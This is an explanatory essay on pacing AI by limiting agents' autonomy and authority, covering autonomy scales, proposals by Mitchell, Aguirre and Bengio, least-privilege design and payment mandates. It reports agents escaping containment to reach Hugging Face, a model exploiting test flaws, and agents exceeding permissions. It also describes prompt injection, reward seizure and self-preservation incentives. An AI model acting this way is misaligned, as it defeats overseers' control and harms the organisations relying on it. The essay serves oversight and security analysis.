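# Limiting the autonomy and authority of AI agents as a way to pace AI

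## What it means to limit an agent's autonomy and authority

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by using tools to take actions over several steps. While a chatbot can draft a reply to a customer, an agent built on the same model can also look up the order, send the reply, issue the refund and update the customer's record. Businesses use agents in software development, data analysis and office work, and their spread has prompted a proposal to slow AI down by limiting what agents may do without a person involved, even as the underlying models improve. The proposal only makes sense if a system's skill is distinct from the freedom and power people give it.

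### How an agent acts

The model at the centre of an agent typically takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a file or move money by itself, so a surrounding program, called the scaffold, carries out such actions for it. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of tools, which are functions that the model's output can trigger, such as searching the web, reading a mailbox, querying a database, running code or making a payment. When the output contains a tool call (the name of a tool and the values to pass to it), the scaffold runs that function and adds the result to the text the model receives next. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the run reaches a limit on time or length. An instruction such as "settle this month's supplier bills" can lead to several hundred tool calls that nobody wrote out in advance.

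Many of these tools need credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and accounts that make other systems accept a call. A payment function, for example, can't make payments without a bank login. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a Chinese legal commentary, traces agents' risks to tools, permissions and connections to outside systems as well as to what the model writes. In one of its cases, a customer-service agent meant to look up orders starts issuing refunds because its permissions are too broad.

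The scaffold also makes limits possible, because a tool call passes through ordinary software before it takes effect. That software can refuse the call, hold it until a person approves it, or run it with a credential that grants less access. Some tools are much easier to limit than others. A function that returns the status of an order can do only that, while a terminal that runs arbitrary code can do whatever the machine's accounts and network connection allow, and nobody can list all of those actions beforehand.

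The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two leading developers. OpenAI describes "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. Lassiter and Bent prefer to describe agents by degree along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time. A rule that applied simply to "agents" could cover both a program that makes a single tool call and one that pursues an objective through many steps.

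### Capability, autonomy and authority

An agent's autonomy is how far its designers mean it to operate without a person's involvement, while its capability is what it can do when only its own skill limits it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision rather than an automatic result of capability, even though people hand more work to a system that makes fewer mistakes. The paper holds the model, the tools, the computer and the user's request constant and varies only the user's role, from operator to observer. An agent that does well on every benchmark still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a mediocre one can run unattended on simple, well-bounded work.

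Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, terms that earlier writers often used interchangeably. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, though they use the word loosely because they accept that a machine may have no true intentions. In practice, agency depends on the range of actions open to the agent. In their example, an agent that can call a calculator but cannot browse the web has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs calculations in the background without supervision. An agent with many tools that stops to ask for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. A developer can therefore limit the two separately, by removing tools to reduce agency or adding supervision to reduce autonomy.

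The "user" in this definition may be a person or another AI system. An agent that answers to another agent at every step would therefore count as barely autonomous, even with no person watching. Only a person's involvement matters for pacing.

Authority here means the powers that people have granted an agent: its credentials, its spending rights, its access to live systems and its right to direct other agents. It overlaps with agency, but the two differ when an agent is able to do things that nobody meant to permit. The Mondaq commentary describes an administrator's agent that keeps a login key in its memory, so that an ordinary user can later induce it to create an unauthorised account. In a larger case in July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation escaped containment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent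 identity and accountability?* concludes from this and similar incidents that an autonomous system's risk depends on its credentials, tools and network access as well as on the model. Huxiu's *从管模型到管行为* (2026), a Chinese account of an article from the Brookings Institution, describes the same problem as a management failure, in which a company knows what its agent is able to do but has never worked out what it is allowed to do.

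An autonomy cap is a limit on what an agent may do unsupervised, set below what it is capable of. One way to impose a cap is an approval gate, where the agent must stop until a person permits the next action. Another is to withhold the credentials an action requires, so that the agent cannot take it.

### One model, three set-ups

Suppose a company uses a model to check a few hundred invoices a month against its purchase orders, and the model passes one in fifty forged invoices. That error rate is a property of the model, so it stays the same however the company sets up the system.

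In the most cautious arrangement, the agent only advises. It reads each invoice and writes "pay" or "query", and an employee makes the payment. The agent has no bank credential, so a forged invoice costs nothing unless the employee follows a recommendation to pay it. The employee has a chance to catch the mistake but may miss it. The Mondaq commentary describes a case in which a finance assistant recommends urgent payment of a forged invoice, and a manager who trusts its explanation approves the transfer.

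Now the company gives the agent a payment credential and lets it pay up to $1,000 at a time, with an employee's approval required above that. A single forged invoice can cost at most $1,000 without approval, but ten forged invoices for $950 each can cost $9,500, and a supplier who learns of the threshold can split a large bill into small ones. If *L* is the limit on one payment and *n* is the number of payments between reviews, the company can lose up to *L* × *n* without approving any of it, and that amount has no limit unless the company also caps the total. With a cap of $5,000 a day and a review every five working days, the company can lose at most $25,000 between reviews.

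As an unsupervised payer, the agent settles every invoice itself, so the most it can now lose through errors is the account balance or whatever limit the bank imposes. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, describe agents as delegated decision-makers whose errors can become unauthorised transactions or changes to critical data.

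The model was the same in all three arrangements, but the most it could cost the company before anyone noticed rose from nothing to $25,000 to everything in the account. The $1,000 gate limits both autonomy and authority, because it sets when a person steps in and how much the agent may spend alone. The two can also vary separately. An adviser that works through the whole pile overnight has high autonomy but almost no authority. An agent that has access to the full account but asks before every payment has a lot of authority but very little autonomy.

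### What pacing means

Pacing AI means deliberately slowing the growth of its capability, or of its use and power in the world. These two aims call for different tools.

To slow capability, developers have to change how they train models, by pausing training runs, making them smaller or spacing them further apart. They also need a way to measure how fast capability is rising. Zvi reports in *AI #196*, a weekly newsletter, that OpenAI has published how its models' pretraining perplexity improved over time and has proposed the figure as a pacing measure. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so a lower number goes with a stronger model. Developers could in principle agree on a limit on how fast it falls.

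Slowing deployment means withholding a finished model from some or all users. Biometric Update reports that in June 2026 a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Because the company could not verify users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. The directive restricted access to the models without changing their capabilities.

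Under a cap on autonomy, developers can keep training models, and the cap need not restrict who can use them. A customer can buy the strongest system on the market and have it process invoices, with a person approving any payment above $1,000. A cap therefore sacrifices less than a pause, since much of the model's usefulness remains. It is also easier to undo, because lifting it only requires changing settings, while a developer that skipped a training run would still have to carry it out. However, a cap must cover more companies than a pause, because few companies can train a frontier model but any business can set up an agent. The limit must either bind all of those businesses or be built into the software they buy.

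The two kinds of pacing overlap inside AI companies, which use their own agents for AI research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examines how much AI speeds up that work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found that AI might be accelerating progress at Anthropic by a factor of two. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the estimate is roughly right, a cap that covered a developer's internal use of agents could also slow capability gains, while a cap on only customers' agents would let developers keep using their own to speed up research.

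### Deployment overhang

Deployment overhang is the gap between the autonomy a model could handle and the autonomy people give it. A capable agent that must consult its user before every action is an extreme case. A cap on autonomy creates this gap deliberately, and the gap widens if models improve while the cap stays the same. The gap may provide a margin of safety, but it may also be a risk, because a company under pressure could remove its approval requirements in an afternoon and move from closely supervised agents to unsupervised ones without any new training.

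Estimating the size of the overhang requires knowing how much autonomy people grant agents and how much the models could handle. Records of how people use agents give some idea of the first. The nearest thing to a measurement of the second is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, that an agent completes with a given probability, often one half. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), dates from 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays its finding that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The same models did poorly where the work called for judgment, and METR's staff scored AI-designed evaluations and found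 none of them useful.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon describes how difficult a task is, and that the tasks behind the established measure are self-contained, with clear criteria for success, unlike most jobs. A week-long horizon therefore does not mean that an agent can safely work alone for a week. The measurement can also depend on how the testers treat cheating, as METR (2026) found in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited flaws in the test environment more often than any public model METR had evaluated on the same scaffold.

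Figures from real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October its agents completed on their own 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes data of this kind as proof that the benchmarks mislead. "Wrong" seems too strong, since the makers of the measure state its limits, but he has good reason to object when people treat a benchmark horizon as enough to justify unsupervised work. The success rate at OpenAI also varied with the job, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The amount of autonomy a model could handle therefore differs between kinds of work, and so does the overhang.

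People who study agents disagree about how much of that gap to keep. Some hold that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, because the risk to people grows with every piece of control they give up. Others would base the limits on an agent's power, with strict limits for one that can move money or alter live systems and few for one that only reads and advises. Those with a more permissive view would start agents under close supervision and widen their autonomy as evidence of their reliability grows. Some critics think autonomy is the wrong thing to limit, because they expect the harm to come from the agents' capabilities and how people use them, which a cap on autonomy would leave in place.

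## The view that fully autonomous agents should not be built

The most restrictive view is that developers should never build fully autonomous agents. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue that people should always keep some control over an agent, because each transfer of control exposes them to more harm. All four work at Hugging Face, which hosts models and publishes software for building agents, and they don't object to agents in general. They released the paper in February 2025 and revised it that October, keeping the same position and five-level scale of autonomy.

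### Who controls what

Mitchell and colleagues define an AI agent as software that can make plans to suit its context in a non-deterministic environment, where the same action can have different results. They grade systems by how much of the program the model controls, using levels adapted from Hugging Face's announcement of smolagents, its library for building agents.

Suppose a shop receives a complaint about a late parcel. At the lowest level, the model summarises the complaint and the program prints the summary, whatever it contains. At the next level, called a router, the model decides whether the complaint is about a refund or a delivery, and the program follows the branch a developer wrote for that case. At the tool-call level, the model also chooses a function's inputs, such as which database to search and which order number to look for. A multi-step agent chooses the next function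 after seeing the result of the last one, and decides when to stop. If none of the available functions can solve the problem, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs a new program, perhaps one that compares the courier's records with the shop's.

| Level | What the model determines | What people still determine |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's flow | The whole flow |
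| Router | When each function runs | How each function works |
| Tool call | How functions run | Which functions run |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, when and how | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

At each higher level, the user gives less input and the developer writes less of the code. The top level differs from the others because no person has written the functions the agent uses, so nobody can read them in advance.

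### Fourteen values and three patterns

The authors next examine how moving a system up the scale affects 14 values. They find three patterns, and some values show more than one.

Inherent risks come from the underlying model and exist at every level of autonomy. For example, language models produce false statements that look correct, and even a simple processor will print them. Mitchell and colleagues find inherent risks for seven values, including accuracy, consistency and truthfulness.

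Greater autonomy may be a benefit or a risk in other areas, such as efficiency. An accurate agent that can handle more kinds of task saves its user more time, but if the agent is inaccurate, the user can spend hours tracing a mistake through a long chain of actions. The paper also places assistiveness, equity, relevance and sustainability in this group.

Autonomy amplifies the risks associated with the remaining nine values, which include accuracy, privacy, safety and security. A false statement that a reader could have corrected may lead a tool-calling system to choose the wrong tool, and a multi-step agent to build further errors on it. On safety, the authors warn that individually harmless actions can combine to do damage. They draw the line at agents that write new code for security reasons. At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can reach and can, for instance,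 block it from contacting third parties. An agent that writes new code can open a breach that no developer foresaw.

They find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy. They conclude that semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control, offer a better balance of benefit and risk, though this also depends on the task and on how people are involved. They want developers to adopt a shared set of autonomy levels, build reliable ways to override agents, and find ways to verify that an agent stays within its limits.

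The paper bases these ratings on statements about agents from product pages, industry surveys, case studies, news articles and research, and reports no experiments of its own. It sorts the claims by the value they concern and judges how each value would change with more autonomy. This method can show what benefits companies promise and how a particular harm might come about, but not how often the harm occurs or how much likelier it is at one level of autonomy than at the next. Measuring that would require running comparable tasks at several levels and counting the failures. The paper also has no rule for weighing one value against another, which it would need in order to say that the risks of full autonomy outweigh its benefits overall. Even the revised version cites web pages consulted in January 2025, when the companies selling agents had little experience of them in use.

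The paper's appendix, which rates each value at each level of autonomy, makes the conclusion look less secure. It lists equity as a risk that rises with autonomy, and humanlikeness as one that may go either way, but the main text has them the other way round. The appendix also lists benefits of full autonomy, including the complete automation of complex processes and possible breakthroughs on climate, which are hard to reconcile with "no clear benefit". A more serious problem is that the appendix describes the risks from the complex interactions of multi-step agents, which the authors would allow, as impossible to predict or prevent. If that is right, the prohibition should start one level lower, and if it is an exaggeration, the similar entries for full autonomy may be exaggerated too.

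### Keeping intelligence, generality and autonomy apart

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, proposes to "close the gates" to AI that is smarter than people, general in what it can do, and autonomous all at once. According to his campaign's website, Keep The Future Human, nobody should build AI with high levels of all three properties until developers can guarantee that the systems are secure.

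Outside that combination, Aguirre wants developers to build what he calls Tool AI, which people can control and use for their own ends. Keep The Future Human's chapter on Tool AI counts systems that are autonomous but not general among the least problematic. A program that bids in online auctions, for instance, may run for months without supervision, but it can do nothing else. Mitchell's scale does not make this distinction, because it does not measure how skilled a system is or how many subjects it covers.

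It is hard to tell when all three levels are high. In an interview reported in TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI*, Aguirre said that today's AI systems mostly "sit there until you ask them to do something", and that only humans currently combine the three properties. This describes chatbots better than it describes recent agents. In METR's latest tests, some models could complete tasks of about a working week, and companies use the same model for programming, research and office work. Whether such an agent already has the forbidden combination depends on how high each level must be, which the phrase "high levels" does not specify.

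Aguirre's enforcement plan partly avoids this problem by regulating computing power. In the chapter *How to not build AGI* (2025), he argues that governments should prohibit some developments, chiefly a runaway process leading to superintelligence, but he thinks institutions must manage the powerful general systems that already exist case by case. The most capable systems need vast numbers of specialised chips, which are scarce, expensive and easier to count than copies of software. Manufacturers could build chips that report their location and connect only to approved chips. A chip could also carry a licence for a fixed amount of computation, so that a regulator could switch off a model by refusing to renew the licence. Because a developer could escape a national ban by moving abroad, Aguirre wants governments, including rivals, to agree on the prohibitions.

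Hard limits on computing power would slow the growth of AI capability, so they are a much stronger form of pacing than a rule about how customers may use agents. But they would do little to limit autonomy specifically, since the same chips and model can run a chatbot or an unsupervised agent. Aguirre's campaign addresses autonomy more directly through strict legal responsibility for developers of highly autonomous, general systems.

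### An AI that explains instead of acting

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing agency from the model itself. The paper, led by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, separates intelligence from agency, which it defines as the ability to change the world in pursuit of goals. AI companies have developed both together because they based AI on human beings. Bengio and colleagues think much of the benefit comes from intelligence and the gravest risk from agency.

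The argument for this view begins with the difficulty of giving an agent the right goal. A developer may specify the goal badly. For example, an agent told to reduce complaints might hide the complaints form. Even if the goal is specified perfectly, the agent may learn a different one that produces good behaviour during training and testing. Almost any goal also gives a capable agent reason to keep itself running and gain resources, since both help it achieve that goal. An agent might also seize control of the mechanism that rewards it, and would then have reason to stop people from taking it back.

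Bengio and colleagues accept that nobody knows how likely such a catastrophe is. They apply the precautionary principle, which calls for caution when the possible harm is extreme and its probability unknown, and cite its use for research on dangerous pathogens and for geoengineering. They also cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superintelligence above 10%. The surveys show that this worry is common among researchers, but they do not measure the risk itself.

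The paper proposes replacing agents with a "Scientist AI" that has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. Developers would train the system to explain what it observes, without rewarding it for pleasing people or changing anything. To stop its forecasts from influencing events, users could ask what would happen in a world where the system did not exist. Under that assumption, the system would have no reason to give a figure that would sway an election.

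According to the 2025 paper, a Scientist AI should become safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computation brings the system closer to it. By contrast, in experiments cited in the paper, current models became more prone to deception as developers trained them with more computation. If this is right, the risk of losing control would not be a reason to slow the growth of a Scientist AI. However, the system described in the paper is a research plan, and the claim rests on theory.

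Scientists could use the system to form hypotheses and design experiments, and AI researchers could use it to develop stronger AI more safely. It could also act as a guardrail on ordinary agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm in that situation, and block it if the probability exceeded a limit set by people. But even if every action stays under the limit, the risk accumulates over many actions. If an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful result is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%. The guardrail would therefore have to assess the risk of whole sequences of actions, particularly if individually harmless steps can combine to do damage, as Mitchell and colleagues fear.

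Opponents of fully autonomous agents also disagree about who should be able to block an agent's actions. Mitchell and colleagues want a person to have that power, while the guardrail proposed by Bengio and colleagues would let a trustworthy model decide, based on how much risk people will tolerate. An agent overseen only by a Scientist AI could therefore be fully autonomous in the sense that it acts without human involvement.

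A system without goals might also become part of an agent. A company could ask a Scientist AI which experiment would be most informative, have a laboratory robot carry it out, feed back the result and ask again. The model would only answer questions, but the whole arrangement would pursue a goal through repeated actions. The proposed safeguards are meant to stop the model from developing or concealing aims of its own, and they offer less protection against a person who connects it to a robot. Companies would have a commercial reason to do so if agents outcompete tools.

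Bengio and colleagues write that developers who build agents anyway can still limit them by narrowing their knowledge to one field, restricting their actions, or shortening the period over which they can plan. A shorter planning period would directly affect the long tasks that recent agents have learned to finish.

The economist Daron Acemoglu has a similar preference, but his argument doesn't assume that any agent malfunctions. In *Two models for agentic AI*, he favours AI that advises people and warns that if everyone has an agent to fight their disputes, the result may resemble the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. An agent trained to win never swerves, so two such agents crash even though each has done what its owner wanted. Unlike the other arguments, this one would still apply if engineers solved the problem of giving agents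 the right goals. But it applies only when agents compete, so it doesn't cover an agent that checks a company's own invoices.

### Have developers already crossed the line?

The top level of autonomy in Mitchell's table requires only that the model create and execute new code. By that wording, every coding agent that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again is fully autonomous. Businesses already use such agents, so on that reading the paper's objection covers a large class of ordinary commercial software. Elsewhere, the paper defines a fully autonomous agent more narrowly, as one that writes and runs its own code "beyond predefined constraints".

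How much the view forbids depends on what counts as a constraint. If any limit counts, the ban applies to almost nothing, because nearly every product has some limit, such as how long it may run. If the constraint has to be a list of functions that a person wrote beforehand, the ban covers even a coding agent confined to a sealed machine with no internet connection.

In an interview for the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Coming Age of Agentic AI* (2025), Mitchell said that agents at the top level of autonomy vary. Some run in a sandbox, an isolated environment in which whoever deploys the agent chooses the software and data it can reach. Others have no such boundary, and she considers these the most dangerous. She mentioned Manus, which its makers call fully autonomous, as an agent that runs in a controlled environment. By her account, then, Manus is at the top of the scale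 but still has constraints of the kind she wants to keep.

Under this answer, the position no longer requires banning every coding agent, but it depends on how well sandboxes work, and Mitchell said they are not foolproof. For example, models sometimes call functions that do not exist in a software package, and attackers have begun to create functions with those names to gain a way in. The OpenAI agents that reached the systems of Hugging Face, Mitchell's employer, in July 2026 had predefined constraints, which failed. The paper calls for better ways to verify that agents stay within bounds, but it sets no standard that a sandbox must meet before an agent may write and run code inside it.

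Mitchell also expects developers to release fully autonomous systems without any human constraints, whatever she recommends. A few years earlier she had assumed that nobody would let a system run untrusted code unsupervised, and she was surprised when companies did so without customers demanding it. She therefore wants researchers to develop stronger safeguards alongside the agents, including safety guarantees that others can verify mathematically. She described her aim as redirecting attention towards security and privacy more than slowing things down. As a proposal for pacing AI, her position is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests. She said that better safeguards are needed "in order to be able to increase autonomy", which comes close to the view that agents should gain freedom as the evidence for their safety improves.

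Some supporters of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, object that AGI would be fully autonomous by nature and could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that any AGI should also remain under some human control. In the interview, however, Mitchell, who does not work on AGI, said that its goal is somewhat at odds with safeguards for agents. People want AGI to find solutions they have not thought of, but making an agent safe requires them to anticipate what it might do. When her interviewer called the paper's position a contradiction, she responded by pointing to openness, which would let independent auditors examine what a system does. Someone who expects large benefits from AGI could accept that this conflict exists and conclude that AGI should take priority over the safeguards, so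 the dispute depends on how much those benefits are worth and whether a less autonomous system could deliver them.

### Does every step up the scale add risk?

Mitchell's scale measures what the model controls inside a program, which doesn't always match how closely a person supervises it. A coding agent that must ask its user before running each program is at the top of her scale, but it has little autonomy by Feng and colleagues' measure, which is based on the user's role. A router that sorts job applications overnight is near the bottom of Mitchell's scale, even if nobody checks its rejections.

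The amount of harm also depends on where the agent works. Mitchell recalled losing three months of work when she ran a command that deletes every file in a directory while one directory higher than she thought. A coding agent could make the same mistake. In a sealed machine that holds only a copy of the files, the mistake would waste a few minutes. On a programmer's laptop it could destroy months of work, and on a shop's live server it could close the business for a day. The agent counts as fully autonomous under the table's wording in all three cases.

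Several examples from the paper and the interview involve no new code. In the interview, Mitchell imagined an agent that reads its user's email and posts on social media, and so publishes a private message from someone else. A multi-step agent with two ordinary tools could do that. The paper similarly warns that an agent with access to a bank account could drain it, which takes only a payment function and a bad decision. A rule against agents that write and run code would not prevent either harm.

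The paper's best reply is that writing code removes the limit on what an agent might do. Developers can notice that email and public posting are a dangerous pair of tools and take one away, but they cannot examine programs that do not exist yet. This is a good reason to treat code execution as a special case, and it explains why the last step could matter more than the earlier ones. It does not show that risk rises at every step. Developers can also still limit the damage from unknown programs by restricting the machine's network connection and credentials, if those restrictions hold.

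Mitchell and colleagues end with an episode from 1980, when American computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared the different warning systems and discovered the error. They draw a fair lesson about keeping human judgment in the loop. But the computers wrote no code of their own and would rank low on the paper's scale of autonomy, yet they would have been far more dangerous with the authority to launch missiles.

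## The view that limits should follow the power an agent holds

The false alarm of 1980 ended safely partly because the computers had no power to launch anything. Some writers would base the rules for an AI agent on what it has the power to do, however intelligent its underlying model is.

### Powers that an inspector can see

Gleb Tsipursky, who helps organisations adopt AI, made this case in September 2026 in Common Dreams, a progressive news site. He was responding to a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would bar developers from building AI that surpasses human cognition and performance. Tsipursky thinks Congress should consider that question but shouldn't wait for agreement on what superintelligence is. He expects that if rules depend on benchmark scores or "human-level" performance, developers will argue over definitions for years while deployment continues.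 An agent's powers are easier to establish because it either can or cannot run code, make a purchase or reach a protected database.

Under his proposal, the required controls would increase with an agent's authority. A tool that summarises memos would face light rules. An agent that can log in to live systems, run code or spend money would need an isolated environment, limited credentials, detailed logs, rate limits, a reliable shutdown mechanism and human approval for high-impact actions. An auditor could check many of these controls in a company's account settings. A model's skill is harder to measure because the result can depend on how testers treat cheating, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

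Tsipursky's main example, the July attack on Hugging Face, fits the argument imperfectly. Nobody had granted OpenAI's agents access to Hugging Face's systems, so a list of their authorised powers would not have included it. They got in because they were skilled enough to break in. A regulator therefore needs to know something about an agent's capability to judge how dangerous a permission is. Tsipursky partly allows for this, because he also wants independent evaluators to test whether agents seek greater privileges or use tools in unintended ways.

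### Registration, recall and existing law

The Center for AI Policy's *AI Agents* (2025) proposes a more detailed scheme built around an "Autonomy Passport". Companies would have to register an agent in a federal system before release if it had advanced capabilities such as handling money, controlling devices or running code. The entry would record what the agent can do, where it can operate, how the company tested its safety and whom to contact in an emergency. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, could quickly suspend a deployment that caused problems. A qualified professional, such as a doctor or grid engineer, would also have to approve any action that could endanger life, move large sums or alter critical infrastructure. The passport concerns an agent's powers as much as its autonomy, unlike an autonomy certificate, which would grade how independently an agent operates.

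One difficulty is that the developer registers the agent before release, but customers grant much of its authority afterwards. The same product might manage one customer's calendar and another's payroll. If the developer has to register the widest powers the product could hold, nearly every general-purpose agent will fall into the strictest category. If customers have to register their own set-ups, a very large number of businesses will have to do so. Recalling an agent would also be easier if it runs on the developer's servers than if customers run their own copies.

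Some of this may not need new legislation. Cihon argued in *Chilling autonomy* (2024) that existing laws on AI, liability, consumer protection and cyber crime give policymakers tools to steer developers towards agents that people can oversee. For example, a company that must compensate customers for its agent's mistakes has a reason to require approval for large payments. But liability usually works through the threat of paying after something goes wrong, while a passport would apply before the agent is on the market.

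Some opponents of broad AI regulation propose many of the same controls. Rivera (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t regulate AI into submission*, supports the Trump administration's rejection of mandatory licensing for AI models, but wants businesses to limit what agents can do. They would give every agent its own identity, access limited to its task, and credentials that expire quickly where practical, and would require human approval for large payments and major system changes. Unlike Tsipursky, he would leave businesses to impose these limits themselves. He cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 53% of organisations said that agents had exceeded their intended permissions, and 47% reported a security incident involving an agent in the previous year. He notes that these are survey findings, not universal rates. They also count somewhat against his preference for voluntary action, since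 the organisations already had good reason to prevent such incidents.

Neither writer is trying to slow AI as a whole. Tsipursky wants companies to adopt it faster, and he thinks strong safeguards will help by increasing trust. His tiers would delay an agent with access to payroll while letting a writing assistant spread freely, so they would pace the growth of AI's power more than the growth of its use.

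### Least privilege

This view rests on the engineering principle of least privilege, under which a person or program gets only the access needed for the job. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), applying this to each separate task has been the ideal since Saltzer and Schroeder described it in 1975, but companies settled for granting access by role. An accounts clerk keeps the same access all day, whether she is paying a bill or looking up an address, because nobody has time to reset her permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out what access the task needs and issue only that. The paper concludes that an agent cannot misuse a credential that was never issued, however capable it becomes. This is true of the missing credential, but a capable agent might still find another one that somebody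 has left within reach.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by cyber agencies from five countries, describes how excess access causes harm. In one scenario, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its email, contracts and financial systems, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker who compromises a minor tool the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments through the agent. Security engineers call such an agent a "confused deputy", meaning a trusted program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The logs look normal because the agent had permission to do everything it did. Narrower permissions would reduce what the attacker could do, and checking permissions at each action would catch any use of access that the company had since withdrawn.

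Companies do not yet apply the principle closely. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares agents with phone apps, which must ask for access to resources such as the user's data, and finds that such fine-grained controls are still uncommon for agents. Agents also do not reliably limit their own access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose a tool with more access than they needed in over 30% of cases.

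People can also set the limits badly. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Some approved actions case by case, while others first set four rules. In the initial sample, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval. Only 16 people in that sample had set rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain (95% interval: about 10 to 40 points). The finding is evidence against asking ordinary users to write their own limits, but it is weak evidence about limits a company's security staff would set.

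OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks, has extended the principle of least privilege from access to decisions. Its rule of "least agency", described in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, gives an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Suppose an agent reorders office supplies. Least privilege would give it access to only the ordering function, but it could still switch suppliers or order far more paper than the office needs. Least agency would also fix the supplier and limit the quantities, so the agent would mainly decide when to reorder.

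### Limits on money

A spending ceiling limits the size of a loss, and a list of approved payees limits who can receive the money. The list protects well against forged invoices, because a forger usually needs the company to pay a new account. Even if the agent accepts the invoice, the bank refuses the transfer. This works only if the agent cannot add payees itself, and it does not stop an approved supplier from overcharging.

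Purchases from unfamiliar shops need something more flexible. AP2's introduction to its payment standard explains that payment systems assume a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted website, so a merchant cannot tell whether a user authorised an agent's purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* addresses this with mandates, which PayPal describes as cryptographically signed records of what the user intended.

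If a user wants an agent to buy running shoes for no more than $120 while she is asleep, she first approves the conditions on a screen run by software that doesn't involve a language model. Her approval creates an "open" mandate, which contains the agent's public key so that no other agent can use it, and which preferably expires when the task should be done. When the agent finds a pair, the merchant signs the exact order and the agent signs a "closed" mandate tied to it. The merchant then checks the order against the user's conditions, and the company that supplies the payment credential checks the payment. Both must use deterministic code, which always gives the same answer for the same input. If misleading text on a web page leads the agent to try to buy $150 shoes, the purchase fails because the price is over her limit, whatever reasons the agent gives.

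The mandate cannot ensure that the shoes are any good, so a bad pair at $119 will pass. The standard also relies on the shopping agent itself not to approve several orders with one permission. The agent must not present another open mandate until it receives a rejection for the last one. But the standard treats the agent as a potential attacker, so it would be safer for the payment company to keep its own record of which mandates have been used.

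### Limits on production code

Production code is the software that customers or staff are using, so an error in it does harm immediately. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner cyber agencies describe an agent that installs security patches and can write to any file on a company's machines. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, destroying records that investigators might need. If its credential allowed it to install patches but not to alter logs, the request to clean up the logs would fail. The agencies recommend keeping agents in isolated environments with no write access to logs.

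Companies can apply the same idea to new software. An agent writes and tests a change on a copy of the program, using a credential that does not work on the live system. An approver who did not write the change reviews it, and a release system with its own credential puts it into use. In a staged release, the change reaches perhaps 1% of customers first. For a shop with 200,000 customers, a faulty checkout page would affect about 2,000 people before the company decided whether to continue. If errors rise, the company restores the previous version.

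The agencies suggest requiring approval from several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and from a person as well when the stakes are high. They also want companies to forbid agents from changing their own privileges, since an agent could otherwise give itself the release credential.

### Limits on data and communication

An agent with read-only access can't change or delete records, but it can still leak them. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) cites EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant silently pass data to outsiders. An agent that can read confidential files therefore also needs limits on where it can send information.

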